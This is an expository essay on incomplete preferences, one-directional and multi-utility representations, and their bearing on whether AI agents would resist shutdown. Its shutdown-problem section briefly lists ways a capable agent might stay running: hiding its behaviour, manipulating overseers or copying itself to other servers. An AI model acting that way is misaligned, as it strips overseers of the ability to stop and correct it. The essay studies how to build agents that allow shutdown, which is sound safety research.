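# Incomplete preferences, one-directional utility functions and the coherence argument for shutdown-resistant AI

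## Preferences with gaps and what a utility function is meant to record

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a career in law and a career in music may be in this position. Decision theorists usually assume that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A utility function then records the agent's preferences by giving each option a number.

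Many AI safety researchers have drawn on this picture to argue that a capable agent will act as though it maximizes expected utility, and that such an agent will usually have a reason to resist being shut down. Critics reply that this prediction depends on the agent having complete preferences, which an AI agent might not have. Both sides use terms that economists and philosophers developed with humans in mind.

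### Weak preference, strict preference and indifference

An agent weakly prefers x to y (x ≿ y) when x is, for that agent, at least as good as y. The agent strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) if it weakly prefers x to y but not y to x. "Prefers" without an adverb normally means strict preference. If the agent weakly prefers x to y and y to x, it is indifferent between them (x ~ y).

An agent's weak preferences are complete if, for any two options, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are transitive if, whenever it weakly prefers x to y and y to z, it also weakly prefers x to z. A preorder is a relation that is transitive and reflexive; for weak preference, reflexivity means that every option is at least as good as itself. A preorder can be complete or incomplete. The strict preferences derived from a preorder form a strict partial order, meaning that they are transitive and the agent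 never strictly prefers an option to itself.

A strict partial order carries less information than the preorder it is derived from. Suppose the only options are tea and coffee, and the agent strictly prefers neither. It might be indifferent between them, or it might be unable to rank them. Its strict preferences are the same in both cases, so a third option is needed to tell the cases apart.

### The sweetening test

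Suppose an agent with transitive weak preferences has no preference between two options, A and B, but prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it must also prefer A+ to B. It weakly prefers A+ to A and A to B, so it weakly prefers A+ to B. If it also weakly preferred B to A+, it would weakly prefer A to A+, which contradicts its preference for A+ over A. So if the agent has no preference between A+ and B, it is not indifferent between A and B. It has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists after some small improvement or worsening of one of the options.

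In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an example with three ice cream flavours: mint (A), mint with chocolate chips (A+) and pistachio (B). On Monday a customer picks at random between pistachio and mint, and on Tuesday between pistachio and mint choc chip. On Wednesday the customer chooses mint choc chip over mint without hesitation. The customer prefers A+ to A but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two.

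Some changes can close the gap. If the shop put raisins in the mint, Thornley would prefer the pistachio. Such preferences are locally incomplete. They would be globally incomplete if no improvement or worsening, however large, could close the gap. Thornley wants AI agents to have globally incomplete preferences between being shut down sooner and later, a condition called POST.

The test depends on finding a suitable third option, so it might miss some gaps. One answer is to define indifference by the agent's other preferences. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, consider the suggestion that someone is indifferent between two things if whatever they prefer to one they prefer to the other, and likewise for whatever they disprefer. On that definition, the test can detect every gap. If an agent has no preference between A and B and is not indifferent either, then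 some third option C compares differently with A than with B. Suppose the agent prefers C to A but not to B. It cannot prefer B to C, since by transitivity it would then prefer B to A. So it has no preference between B and C, and C plays the part of the chocolate chips. The other cases work the same way.

### Do people have gaps?

Doubts about completeness are as old as the modern theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern called it "very dubious" as an idealization in 1944, and the mathematician Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms in 1962. Dorr and colleagues quote both remarks, though they defend completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the sweetening test from a hint by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, through a version that Duncan Luce credited to Howard Raiffa in 1958, to the philosopher Ronald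 de Sousa in 1974.

Joseph Raz's famous example is the choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they do not seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one. The same reasoning can apply to any two options with very different kinds of merit, which is why Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls hard comparisons "ubiquitous". Chang's examples include comparing the creativity of Mozart with that of Michelangelo, and an afternoon at a museum with a hike in the woods.

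In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) answers the objection that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we just do not know which, with a case where ignorance is a poor explanation. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie with cream still does not taste better to you than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes better to you now, so there seems to be no fact you have missed.

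Raz and Chang write mainly about value, and a gap in value does not automatically produce a gap in preference. Chang holds that such options are comparable by a fourth relation, "on a par". The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. Someone facing such a pair could prefer one of them and so have no gap. Raz's and Chang's examples are therefore stronger evidence that preference gaps are possible and reasonable than that everyone has them.

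Dorr and colleagues deny that gaps are even possible. Their premise is that to prefer x to y is to like x more than y. It sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but does not prefer it, and languages such as Irish and Finnish naturally express preference with a comparative like "like more". They add a general principle about comparatives, roughly that if two things are not equally F, one of them is more F. They conclude that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences over the things they have any preferences about. On their view, an apparent gap is a preference or an indifference that the person has failed to detect.

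*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) defends the general principle by appealing to inferences that sound valid on any subject. For example, if Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) replies to another argument by Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, which rests on the principle that if x is good and y is not good, x is better than y. It is still an open question whether the general principle holds for "better" and "likes more" in ordinary English, but this matters less for AI, because we can also ask what an agent would choose.

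### Attitudes and patterns of choice

"Preference" can mean a state of mind, such as liking one thing more or judging it better, or a pattern of choice. Thornley uses the word in the behavioural sense: an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Thornley does not suggest that human preferences are only patterns of choice. The definition suits an engineer who wants to keep an AI agent from resisting shutdown, because the engineer cares about what the agent does.

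On this definition the ice cream customer clearly has a gap. Dorr and colleagues suggest that even someone who analyses preference behaviourally should instead say that an agent prefers whichever option it is *more* disposed to choose, and is indifferent if it is equally disposed to choose either. The customer would then be indifferent between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint choc chip. This removes the gap but violates transitivity, because the customer still prefers mint choc chip to mint. The new definition renames the behaviour without showing that it is impossible, and a short computer program could choose in exactly this way.

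Experiments on people are harder to interpret. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count a preference as real only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of presentation. They then describe a study by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues about two programmes for a polluted beach, one cleaning it completely for $750,000 a year and the other partially for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw one programme in full and the other with one figure missing, and supplied the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12% of cases. Results like this are good evidence that many people have no settled ranking, but weaker evidence of gaps in the strict sense, because the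 experimenters did not slightly improve one programme to see whether a preference would appear.

Writers who agree that an agent has a gap may still disagree about what it will do. Thornley thinks it chooses at random. Others, including the economist Truman Bewley and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, think it keeps what it already has. Suppose the customer is holding a mint choc chip cone and someone offers to swap it for pistachio, and then to swap the pistachio for plain mint. A customer who chooses at random may accept both swaps and end up with a worse cone than the original. Philosophers call this kind of sequence a money pump. A customer who keeps the status quo avoids it by refusing the first swap. Thornley objects to this reading because some sets of options have no obvious status quo. For example, a customer who doesn't have a cone yet has nothing to keep.

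An observer could look for other signs of a gap. Cailloux and Destercke mention a proposal to infer one when a person will pay a small price to postpone the decision.

### Lotteries and expected utility

Agents rarely know exactly what their actions will bring about, so the theory needs preferences over uncertain prospects as well. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is simply a lottery with one entry. Given a utility u for each outcome, the expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities, weighted by probability:

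EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If mint choc chip has utility 5 and mint has utility 3, a coin flip between them has expected utility 4.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some choice of u, if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third is independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. For example, someone who prefers mint choc chip to mint must also prefer a coin flip between mint choc chip and pistachio to a coin flip between mint and pistachio. The fourth is continuity, which excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and is offered a gamble that yields either X or Z. It prefers the gamble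 to Y if the chance of X is high enough, and Y to the gamble if the chance of Z is high enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness in their theorem rather than deriving it. Savage did the same in his later theory, which also obtains the agent's probabilities from its preferences. As Cailloux and Destercke point out, his first axiom already makes every pair of acts comparable.

In the standard theory, u(x) is at least as great as u(y) exactly when the agent weakly prefers x to y, so we can infer preferences from the order of the numbers and vice versa. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so a function that works in both directions cannot represent preferences with gaps. In the ice cream example, mint and mint choc chip need different numbers. The agent neither prefers pistachio to either of them nor prefers either of them to pistachio, so pistachio's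 number would have to equal both, which is impossible. A one-directional function could instead give higher numbers to preferred options without every higher number indicating a preference. Gerard Debreu established when two-directional functions exist, and Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg did the same for one-directional functions.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design an AI agent that shuts down when its operators ask it to, does not cause or prevent that request, and otherwise does its work competently.

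Getting all of this at once is difficult because an agent that pursues a goal well can usually achieve more of it by staying in operation. Thornley lists some ways a capable agent might do so, such as hiding its behaviour, manipulating its overseers or copying itself to other servers.

Whether an agent's preferences are complete directly affects whether it would try to delay shutdown. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, it is indifferent between them, so a small improvement in what it could achieve by running longer is enough to make it prefer the late shutdown. If it has a gap between the two instead, it may still have no preference after the improvement.

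Agents with gaps raise two questions. The mathematical question is how much of such an agent's preferences a utility function, or a set of them, can record. The practical question is whether gaps weaken the argument that capable agents will maximize expected utility and resist shutdown, and whether agents trained to have gaps would in fact allow shutdown. The practical question depends on the mathematical one because the prediction of resistance starts from the claim that a capable agent has a utility function. If an agent with gaps can also have one, in the weaker one-directional sense, then having a utility function does not by itself imply that the agent will prefer a later shutdown whenever staying on would bring it a little more of what it values.

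## What a single utility function can and cannot record

An agent with complete and transitive preferences can lack a two-directional utility function only if its preferences involve more distinctions than the real numbers can keep apart. In 1954 Gerard Debreu found that such an agent has a two-directional utility function if and only if its options contain a countable order-dense subset.

### Debreu's condition

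A set is countable if its members can be put in a list, even an endless one. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but the real numbers are not. A subset Z of the options is order-dense if, whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y, Z contains some z with x ≿ z ≿ y. Since z may be x or y itself, a countable set of options always has a countable order-dense subset, namely the whole set. A continuous quantity such as money also has one if the agent always prefers more, because there is a fraction between any two real numbers.

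The condition is enough because we can use the markers to build a utility function. We list them as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and give each zₙ a weight of 1/2ⁿ. An option gets the weight of zₙ once if it is at least as good as zₙ, and a second time if it is strictly better. Its utility is the sum of these weights, which never exceeds 2.

Suppose the agent strictly prefers x to y, and let zₙ be a marker between them. By transitivity, x gets every weight that y gets. It also gets more from zₙ than y does. If y is not as good as zₙ, y gets nothing from zₙ and x gets the weight at least once. If y is as good as zₙ, the agent is indifferent between the two, so y gets the weight once, while x is strictly better than zₙ and gets it twice. Either way, u(x) > u(y). *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2026) uses a more general version of this sum for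 agents with gaps.

Lexicographic preferences fail Debreu's condition. Suppose a patient scores treatments for safety and comfort, each on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and every combination of scores is available. The patient always prefers the safer treatment and considers comfort only when two treatments are equally safe. These preferences are complete and transitive. Any treatment that ranks between the most and least comfortable treatments with safety t must also have safety t. An order-dense subset therefore needs at least one treatment for each of the uncountably many values of t, so it cannot be countable.

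A direct proof also shows that no utility function can represent the patient's preferences. If a function u did, there would be an interval between u(t, 0) and u(t, 1) for each t, because the patient prefers the treatment (t, 1) to the treatment (t, 0). If t′ is greater than t, the patient prefers even the least comfortable treatment at t′ to the most comfortable one at t, so the interval for t′ would lie above the interval for t. No two intervals would overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many values of t but only countably many fractions.

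The difficulty comes from the continuous scale for safety. If the patient rounds safety to the nearest hundredth, then 200 times the rounded safety score plus the comfort score is a utility function, because a step of one hundredth in safety adds 2 and comfort never adds more than 1.

### Why gaps rule out a two-directional function

Gaps rule out a two-directional function for a simpler reason, which applies however few options there are. For any x and y, either u(x) ≥ u(y), so x ≿ y, or u(y) ≥ u(x), so y ≿ x.

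The same proof applies to any scale on which every two values are comparable, so replacing the real numbers with another such scale does not help us represent the preferences of an agent with gaps. It does help with the patient's lexicographic preferences, which we could represent by pairs of numbers, comparing the first entries and using the second to break ties.

We could require only that u(x) > u(y) exactly when the agent strictly prefers x to y. Such a function can exist even if the agent cannot compare some options. If the only options are tea and coffee and the agent cannot rank them, giving both the number 0 correctly records that it strictly prefers neither. But no such function exists for the ice cream customer, because pistachio (B) would again need the same number as both mint choc chip (A+) and mint (A).

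The general condition is negative transitivity, which means that if the agent strictly prefers neither x to y nor y to z, it does not strictly prefer x to z. *On the Preference Relations with Negatively Transitive Asymmetric Part. I* (2013) cites Peter Fishburn's theorem that this condition is enough for a utility function to exist if the agent never strictly prefers both x to y and y to x, and the options fall into countably many groups of equally ranked options.

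When strict preferences are transitive, negative transitivity fails only if three options form the ice cream pattern. Suppose the agent strictly prefers x to z, but does not strictly prefer x to y or y to z. It cannot strictly prefer y to x, since it would then strictly prefer y to z. Nor can it strictly prefer z to y, since it would then strictly prefer x to y. So it has no strict preference between y and either of the others, and x, z and y correspond to A+, A and B. A function can therefore record strict preference in both directions only if the sweetening test cannot detect any gaps in the agent's preferences.

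### Building a one-directional function

A one-directional utility function has to meet two conditions:

- if x ~ y, then u(x) = u(y);
- if x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y).

Economists also call it a Richter-Peleg representation, after Richter's *Revealed Preference Theory* (1966) and Peleg's *Utility Functions for Partially Ordered Topological Spaces* (1970). The inequality in the second condition must be strict, because otherwise a function that assigned 0 to every option would qualify.

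If there are finitely many options and the agent's preferences are transitive, we can construct such a function by setting u(x) to the number of options below x, meaning the options the agent considers strictly worse than x. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, then y and everything below y are below x, so u(x) is at least u(y) + 1. If the agent is indifferent between x and y, the same options are below both, so u(x) equals u(y). In the ice cream example, mint choc chip has one flavour below it and scores 1, while mint and pistachio score 0.

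The scores partly depend on what else is on offer. Suppose the shop adds pistachio with nuts, and pistachio with nuts and chocolate sauce, which the customer likes even more. Suppose also that there is a gap between every pistachio and every mint. The best pistachio now scores 2 and mint choc chip still scores 1, although the customer has no preference between them. The pistachio scores higher because the shop stocks more kinds of pistachio.

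Counting does not work when an option has infinitely many others below it. If the options are countable, we can instead list them as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and give each xₙ a weight of 1/2ⁿ. We then define u(x) as the total weight of the options that the agent strictly prefers x to. This total is never more than 1. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, then by transitivity u(x) includes every weight in u(y) and also the weight of y itself. So every agent with transitive preferences over countably many options has a one-directional utility function, however many gaps those preferences have.

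Ranking the options by their numbers alone produces a completion, which is a complete preference relation that keeps all the agent's preferences and indifferences and fills the gaps. When we count the three original flavours, the completion has the customer indifferent between mint and pistachio and preferring mint choc chip to both. A completion always exists, even when no utility function does. Minguzzi (2009), in *Time functions as utilities*, derives this from a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn and notes that every gap can be filled with a strict preference.

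Minguzzi, a mathematical physicist, noticed that relativity theory uses the same kind of function. A time function gives each event a number, and an event that can influence another always gets the lower number. Some pairs of events are too far apart for either to influence the other. Each time function puts such a pair in some order or makes them simultaneous, but two valid time functions can order them differently. Two valid one-directional utility functions can likewise rank a pair of options differently when there is a gap between them.

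### Peleg's theorem and continuity

The weighted sum requires a countable list of options, and it can give very different numbers to options that are almost the same. For example, if the options are all the fractions between 0 and 1 and the agent prefers larger ones, the sum jumps at every fraction. Economists usually want a continuous utility function, so that small changes in an option make only small changes in its number.

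Peleg gave conditions under which a continuous function exists. They apply to a strict partial order on a topological space, meaning a set of options with a notion of closeness. In Minguzzi's restatement there are three:

- Openness: for every option x, the set of options worse than x is open. If y is worse than x, so is every option close enough to y.
- Separability: there is a countable set of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some member of the set is strictly worse than x and strictly better than y.
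- Spaciousness: whenever x ≻ y, the options worse than x include the closure of the set of options worse than y, that is, those options together with all their limits.

Under these conditions there is a continuous function u with u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y. Peleg's theorem concerns only strict preference, so it does not by itself guarantee that u assigns equal numbers to indifferent options.

An agent might score plans on cost and speed and prefer one plan to another only if it scores strictly higher on both. This order meets all three of Peleg's conditions, and the sum of the two scores is a continuous function of the required kind. If the agent also prefers a plan that ties on one score and is higher on the other, openness fails. A plan that ties on cost and scores lower on speed is worse, but the slightest increase in its cost score means it is no longer worse. The sum still works, as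 Gorno and Monteiro point out, so Peleg's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also never hold for a finite set of options with any strict preferences, because separability requires another option strictly between any two that the agent ranks.

Continuity is useful when an agent has infinitely many options. A continuous function always reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded range of scores, so at least one option there is maximal, meaning the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. But Peleg's theorem supplies only one function. *Spacetimes via Continuous posets* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem by Vladimir Levin, which has stronger topological assumptions and yields a family of functions that together determine the order.

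### When a one-directional function exists

Peleg's conditions do not determine exactly which agents have a one-directional function, continuous or not. For agents with transitive preferences there is a fairly simple answer, which Gorno and Monteiro trace to Herden in 1989 and Hack and colleagues in 2022. It uses yes-or-no tests in which, if one option passes, so does every option at least as good. Such an agent has a one-directional function if and only if some countable collection of these tests includes, for every pair with x ≻ y, a test that x passes and y fails.

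Given the tests, we can define an option's utility as the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which it passes the nth test. Indifferent options pass the same tests, so they have equal utility. A strictly preferred option passes every test the other passes and at least one more, so its utility is higher. Conversely, given a one-directional function, we can use the tests "is its utility greater than q?" for every fraction q. There are countably many of these tests, and they separate any two different utilities because some fraction lies between them. In the ice cream example, the single test "is it at least as good as mint choc chip?" is enough.

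Gorno and Monteiro's own theorem covers preferences that need not be complete or even transitive. It has two conditions, strong acyclicity and separability.

Strong acyclicity means that if a chain of weak preferences leads from an option back to itself, every link in the chain is an indifference. A one-directional utility function can exist only if this condition holds. Along the chain x₁ ≿ x₂ ≿ … ≿ x₁, utility never rises and ends at its starting value, so it must be constant. A strict preference would make it fall, so the chain cannot contain one. If the options are countable, strong acyclicity is also enough to guarantee that such a function exists.

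This condition allows gaps but not intransitive indifference. The ice cream customer has many one-directional functions if we describe the customer's choices as gaps. If we instead follow Dorr and colleagues and describe them as indifference, the customer has a cycle, mint ~ pistachio ~ mint choc chip ≻ mint, and no utility function of either kind. Gorno and Monteiro note a similar limit in models of people who cannot detect small differences. Suppose each cup of coffee in a series is slightly sweeter than the one before. Someone who is indifferent between each cup and the next but strictly prefers the first to the last has no one-directional function.

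Separability concerns the transitive closure of the preferences, which adds every comparison that a chain of weak preferences implies. It replaces Debreu's single markers with layers of options. Layers never overlap, and no layer contains two options that the agent strictly ranks. All strict preferences between two layers favor the same layer. When x ≻ y, the layers separate x from y if, for some layer, x is at least as good as one of its members and y is not strictly better than any of them. The closure is separable if countably many layers can separate every such pair, possibly after we add imaginary options. When preferences are complete, the theorem reduces to Debreu's.

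The need for imaginary options is the least intuitive part of the definition. Given a one-directional function u, Gorno and Monteiro add an imaginary copy of each option x for every fraction q below u(x), and rank the copy below x. All the copies for a given q form one layer. If u(x) > u(y), then for any fraction q between the two numbers, x ranks above its own copy in layer q, while y ranks above none of the copies in that layer. They also show that adding imaginary options is sometimes unavoidable, by constructing an incomplete order that has a one-directional function but no countable set of separating layers among the original options.

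Some agents with gaps have no one-directional function. One example is an agent that ranks infinite sequences of generations, where each generation has a level of welfare between 0 and 1. The agent ranks one sequence at least as good as another if, after we reorder finitely many of its generations, it gives every generation at least as much welfare. This rule leaves many pairs unranked. Gorno and Monteiro prove that a one-directional function for this relation would be exactly a social welfare function that treats generations equally and rises whenever one generation gains and none loses. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such function exists.

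### What the numbers no longer reveal

When u is only one-directional, equal numbers can mean either indifference or a gap, and a higher number can mean either a strict preference or a gap. The inequality u(x) > u(y) implies only that the agent does not weakly prefer y to x. Gorno and Monteiro report that Mukul Majumdar and Amartya Sen stressed this loss of information in 1976 and called such functions "transparent quasi-representations".

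The function that assigns 1 to mint choc chip and 0 to mint and pistachio is a one-directional function for the customer with gaps. It is also a two-directional function for a second customer, who is indifferent between mint and pistachio and prefers mint choc chip to both. The two customers behave differently when offered mint choc chip or pistachio, but we cannot tell from the numbers alone which customer the function describes.

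An agent can also have many one-directional functions that put its options in different orders, whereas any two-directional functions it has share the same order and differ only in how far apart the numbers are. In the ice cream example, the only requirement is u(A+) > u(A). Pistachio can be below both mints, above both, between them or equal to either, and each position is equally faithful to the customer's preferences.

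The same is true of an AI agent that prefers to accomplish more before a given shutdown time but has a gap between any two different shutdown times. One of its one-directional functions gives every late shutdown a higher number than every early shutdown, and another does the reverse. Both meet the definition, so the first function is not evidence that the agent prefers a late shutdown. This loss of information led economists to represent preferences with sets of functions. The question of what one function can record also arises for lotteries, where Robert Aumann proved a one-directional counterpart of the expected utility theorem.

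### Choosing from more than one menu

A one-directional function is still useful for choosing. Any option with the highest number on a menu is maximal, because if the agent strictly preferred another available option, that option would have a higher number. *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015) gives this as a reason for using such functions even though they do not fully describe the preferences.

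The highest-numbered option need not be the only maximal one. The customer strictly prefers neither mint choc chip nor pistachio to the other, so both are maximal on a menu of the two, but a function that assigns 1 to mint choc chip and 0 to pistachio identifies only mint choc chip. In 1980 White proved that an option is maximal exactly when at least one of the agent's one-directional functions gives it the highest number. White's theorem assumes that the agent has such a function, and Gorno and Monteiro's theorem establishes when one exists.

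White also proved that one function can pick out all the maximal options at once, but only for agents with complete preferences. Gorno and Monteiro show that, for a single menu, this is also possible with incomplete preferences. If a transitive agent has a one-directional function, then for each menu it has one that gives the highest number to exactly the maximal options on that menu.

We can construct it from any one-directional function whose values lie between 0 and 1. The new function assigns 1 to every maximal option on the menu and to every option that the agent finds indifferent to one of them. An option keeps its original value if the agent strictly prefers something on the menu to it. For every other option, the new function adds 1 to the original value.

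Suppose the starting values are 0.5 for mint choc chip and 0.25 for each of the others. When the menu is mint choc chip and pistachio, the new function assigns 1 to both and leaves mint at 0.25. When the menu is mint and pistachio, it assigns 1 to both and 1.5 to mint choc chip. Both functions rank mint choc chip above mint, as the preference requires, but the first ranks pistachio equal to mint choc chip and the second ranks it equal to mint.

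No single function works for both menus. The table shows pistachio in each possible position, with mint choc chip fixed at 2 and mint at 0.

| Pistachio's number | Highest on {A+, B} | Highest on {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A+ | A |
| 0 | A+ | A and B |
| 1 | A+ | B |
| 2 | A+ and B | B |
| 3 | B | B |

Both options are maximal on each menu, so the right function would have two entries in each column. No row does, and no other choice of numbers would work. Two entries on {A+, B} require u(A+) = u(B), and two on {A, B} require u(A) = u(B), so u(A+) would equal u(A) even though A+ is preferred to A. Gorno and Monteiro use this example to show that the function must sometimes depend on the menu.

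The single-menu result also depends on transitivity. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a to b and is indifferent between b and c, but does not compare a with c. Both a and c are maximal on the menu {a, c}. Yet every one-directional function has u(a) > u(b) = u(c), so c never has the highest number.

An agent that favours the same option whenever it is maximal avoids the conflict between menus. Gorno and Monteiro show that if a transitive agent has a one-directional utility function, then for any option it has one that ranks that option highest, perhaps in a tie, on every menu where the option is maximal. The last row of the table is such a function for pistachio.

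A single one-directional function can fail to fit the agent's picks when they vary. The customer picks at random between pistachio and mint on Monday, and between pistachio and mint choc chip on Tuesday. Suppose the picks are mint and then pistachio. If the customer maximized the same function on both days, then u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(A+). Mint would then have at least as high a number as mint choc chip, which is impossible for a one-directional function. If a fair coin decides each pick, this happens one week in four. In the other three cases, some row of the table fits both picks.

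Richter's theorem covers records of choice like this one in general. An agent reveals x to be at least as good as y if it chooses x when y is available, and reveals x to be better if it also rejects y. Wakker (1989) credits Richter with the main result of revealed preference theory, which is that a complete and transitive preference relation can account for an agent's choices if and only if they satisfy a condition called congruency. Congruency requires that if a chain of choices reveals x to be at least as good as y, the agent never reveals y to be better than x. This rules out much the same cycles as strong acyclicity, but in choices, and it requires no assumptions about the structure of the options.

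A customer violates congruency by choosing mint on Monday, pistachio on Tuesday and mint choc chip on Wednesday. Monday's choice reveals mint to be at least as good as pistachio, and Tuesday's reveals pistachio to be at least as good as mint choc chip, but on Wednesday the customer takes mint choc chip and rejects mint. No complete and transitive preference relation can account for all three choices, even though the customer chose a maximal option each day.

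## What a set of utility functions recovers

Two utility functions can together record everything about the ice cream customer's preferences that a single function loses. Suppose u₁ assigns 2 to mint choc chip (A+), 1 to mint (A) and 0 to pistachio (B), while u₂ assigns them 1, 0 and 2. Both functions rank mint choc chip above mint. But u₁ ranks pistachio below both mint flavours and u₂ ranks it above both, which matches the customer's gaps between pistachio and each mint flavour.

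A multi-utility representation, or multi-utility for short, is a set of functions that works this way for every pair of options. The agent weakly prefers x to y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set. It follows that:

- the agent strictly prefers x to y if no function ranks y higher and at least one ranks x higher;
- it is indifferent if every function gives x and y equal numbers;
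- it has a gap if one function ranks x higher and another ranks y higher.

So u₁ and u₂ are each only one-directional, but together they represent the customer's preferences in both directions. The pair also identifies every option the customer might choose, which are the maximal ones. An option is maximal unless another option on the menu scores at least as high on both functions and higher on one. Both flavours are therefore maximal on a menu of mint choc chip and pistachio, and also on a menu of mint and pistachio. No single one-directional function gives the right result for both menus.

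The two utility functions do not determine which maximal option the customer will take. We could add a rule, such as choosing the option whose lower score is highest. But an agent that ranked options by that rule would have complete preferences, because each option's lower score is a single number.

Two functions are also enough for an AI agent that ranks outcomes within each shutdown time but not between times. Let t(x) be the hour of shutdown in outcome x, as a whole number, and let w(x) measure how much the agent accomplishes, from 0 up to but not including 1. The two functions are w(x) + t(x) and w(x) − t(x). When two outcomes have the same shutdown time, both functions rank them by w. When shutdown comes later in x than in y, the first function ranks x higher and the second ranks y higher, because the times differ by at least 1 and the values of w differ by less than 1. The first function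 alone would represent a preference for later shutdown, but the two together represent no preference between x and y because they disagree.

### Every preorder has a multi-utility

Evren and Ok (2011) developed the general theory of these sets in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*. They showed that every preorder has a multi-utility. We can prove this with a yes-or-no function for each option z, called the z-test, which gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to every other option.

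Suppose the agent weakly prefers x to y. If y passes a test, then by transitivity x passes it too, so x scores at least as high as y on every test. Now suppose the agent does not weakly prefer x to y. Then x fails the y-test, but y passes it, because every option is at least as good as itself. So x scores at least as high as y on every test exactly when x ≿ y. For the ice cream customer, the tests are:

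| | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+-test | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A-test | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B-test | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The proof uses only transitivity and reflexivity. *Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) points out that, conversely, any relation with a multi-utility must have both properties. If we know only that an agent has a multi-utility, we can conclude only that its weak preferences form a preorder.

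The result even covers agents that have no one-directional function, such as the patient who always puts safety before comfort. This patient's preferences are complete, so a one-directional function would also be two-directional, and they have no two-directional function. The tests represent these preferences, but there are uncountably many tests, and no countable set of functions is enough. If a countable set v₁, v₂, v₃, … were enough, we could rescale each function to lie between 0 and 1 and add up vₙ/2ⁿ. When the patient strictly prefers x to y, no term in the sum is lower for x and at least one is higher, so the sum would be a one-directional function. Alcantud and colleagues note that, by the same argument, the ranking of infinite sequences of generations has no countable multi-utility, since it also lacks a one-directional function.

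Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones*, measure a preorder's complexity by its dimension, the smallest number of functions that can represent it. Their example is a casino owner who wants games to be hard to predict. The owner weakly prefers one game to another if the first game's most likely outcome is no more probable than the second's, its two most likely outcomes are no more probable in total, and so on. Representing these preferences takes n − 1 functions for games with n possible outcomes.

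Suppose one game has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and another has three with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second game's most likely outcome is less probable than the first's, but its two most likely outcomes have a total probability of 0.8, against 0.75 for the first, so the owner has a gap between the games. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is a one-directional function for the owner's preferences. It is 1.50 bits for the first game and 1.52 for the second. An owner who maximizes entropy will always choose a maximal game, but you can't tell from the two entropies alone that the owner had a gap.

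### Sets whose members are all one-directional

The A-test gives mint choc chip and mint the same number, so a customer who maximized it when choosing between them might take the mint, which is not maximal. We can avoid this by requiring every function in the set to be one-directional. Maximizing any one of them then leads to a maximal option, and the set still records all the preferences.

Alcantud and colleagues prove that an agent has such a set if and only if it has a one-directional function. Given any multi-utility and any one-directional function f, the set consists of the functions v + αf for every v in the multi-utility and every positive fraction α. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, then v(x) is at least v(y) and f(x) is greater than f(y), so the sum is greater for x. If the agent is indifferent, the sums are equal because both parts are. If it does not weakly prefer x to y,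 some v gives x a lower number than y, and v + αf does too when α is small enough.

For example, let f assign 1 to mint choc chip and 0 to the other two flavours. Adding half of f to the B-test gives 0.5 to mint choc chip, 0 to mint and 1 to pistachio. This function still ranks pistachio highest, and it now correctly ranks mint choc chip above mint.

Both this construction and the tests can require infinitely many functions. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, looked for conditions under which finitely many are enough, so that an option's utility is a finite vector. The preferences have to be "not too incomplete", which Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon (2026), in *Maximal Elements of Preferences on Compact Spaces from Optimization of One-Way Utilities*, restate as the condition that no infinite collection of options has a gap between every two of them. If this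 and a mild continuity condition hold, and each option can be described by a fixed number of real-valued scores, then finitely many functions represent the preorder. These functions are upper semicontinuous, meaning that a slight change to an option can make its number drop suddenly but not jump up, so each function reaches a maximum on any closed and bounded menu.

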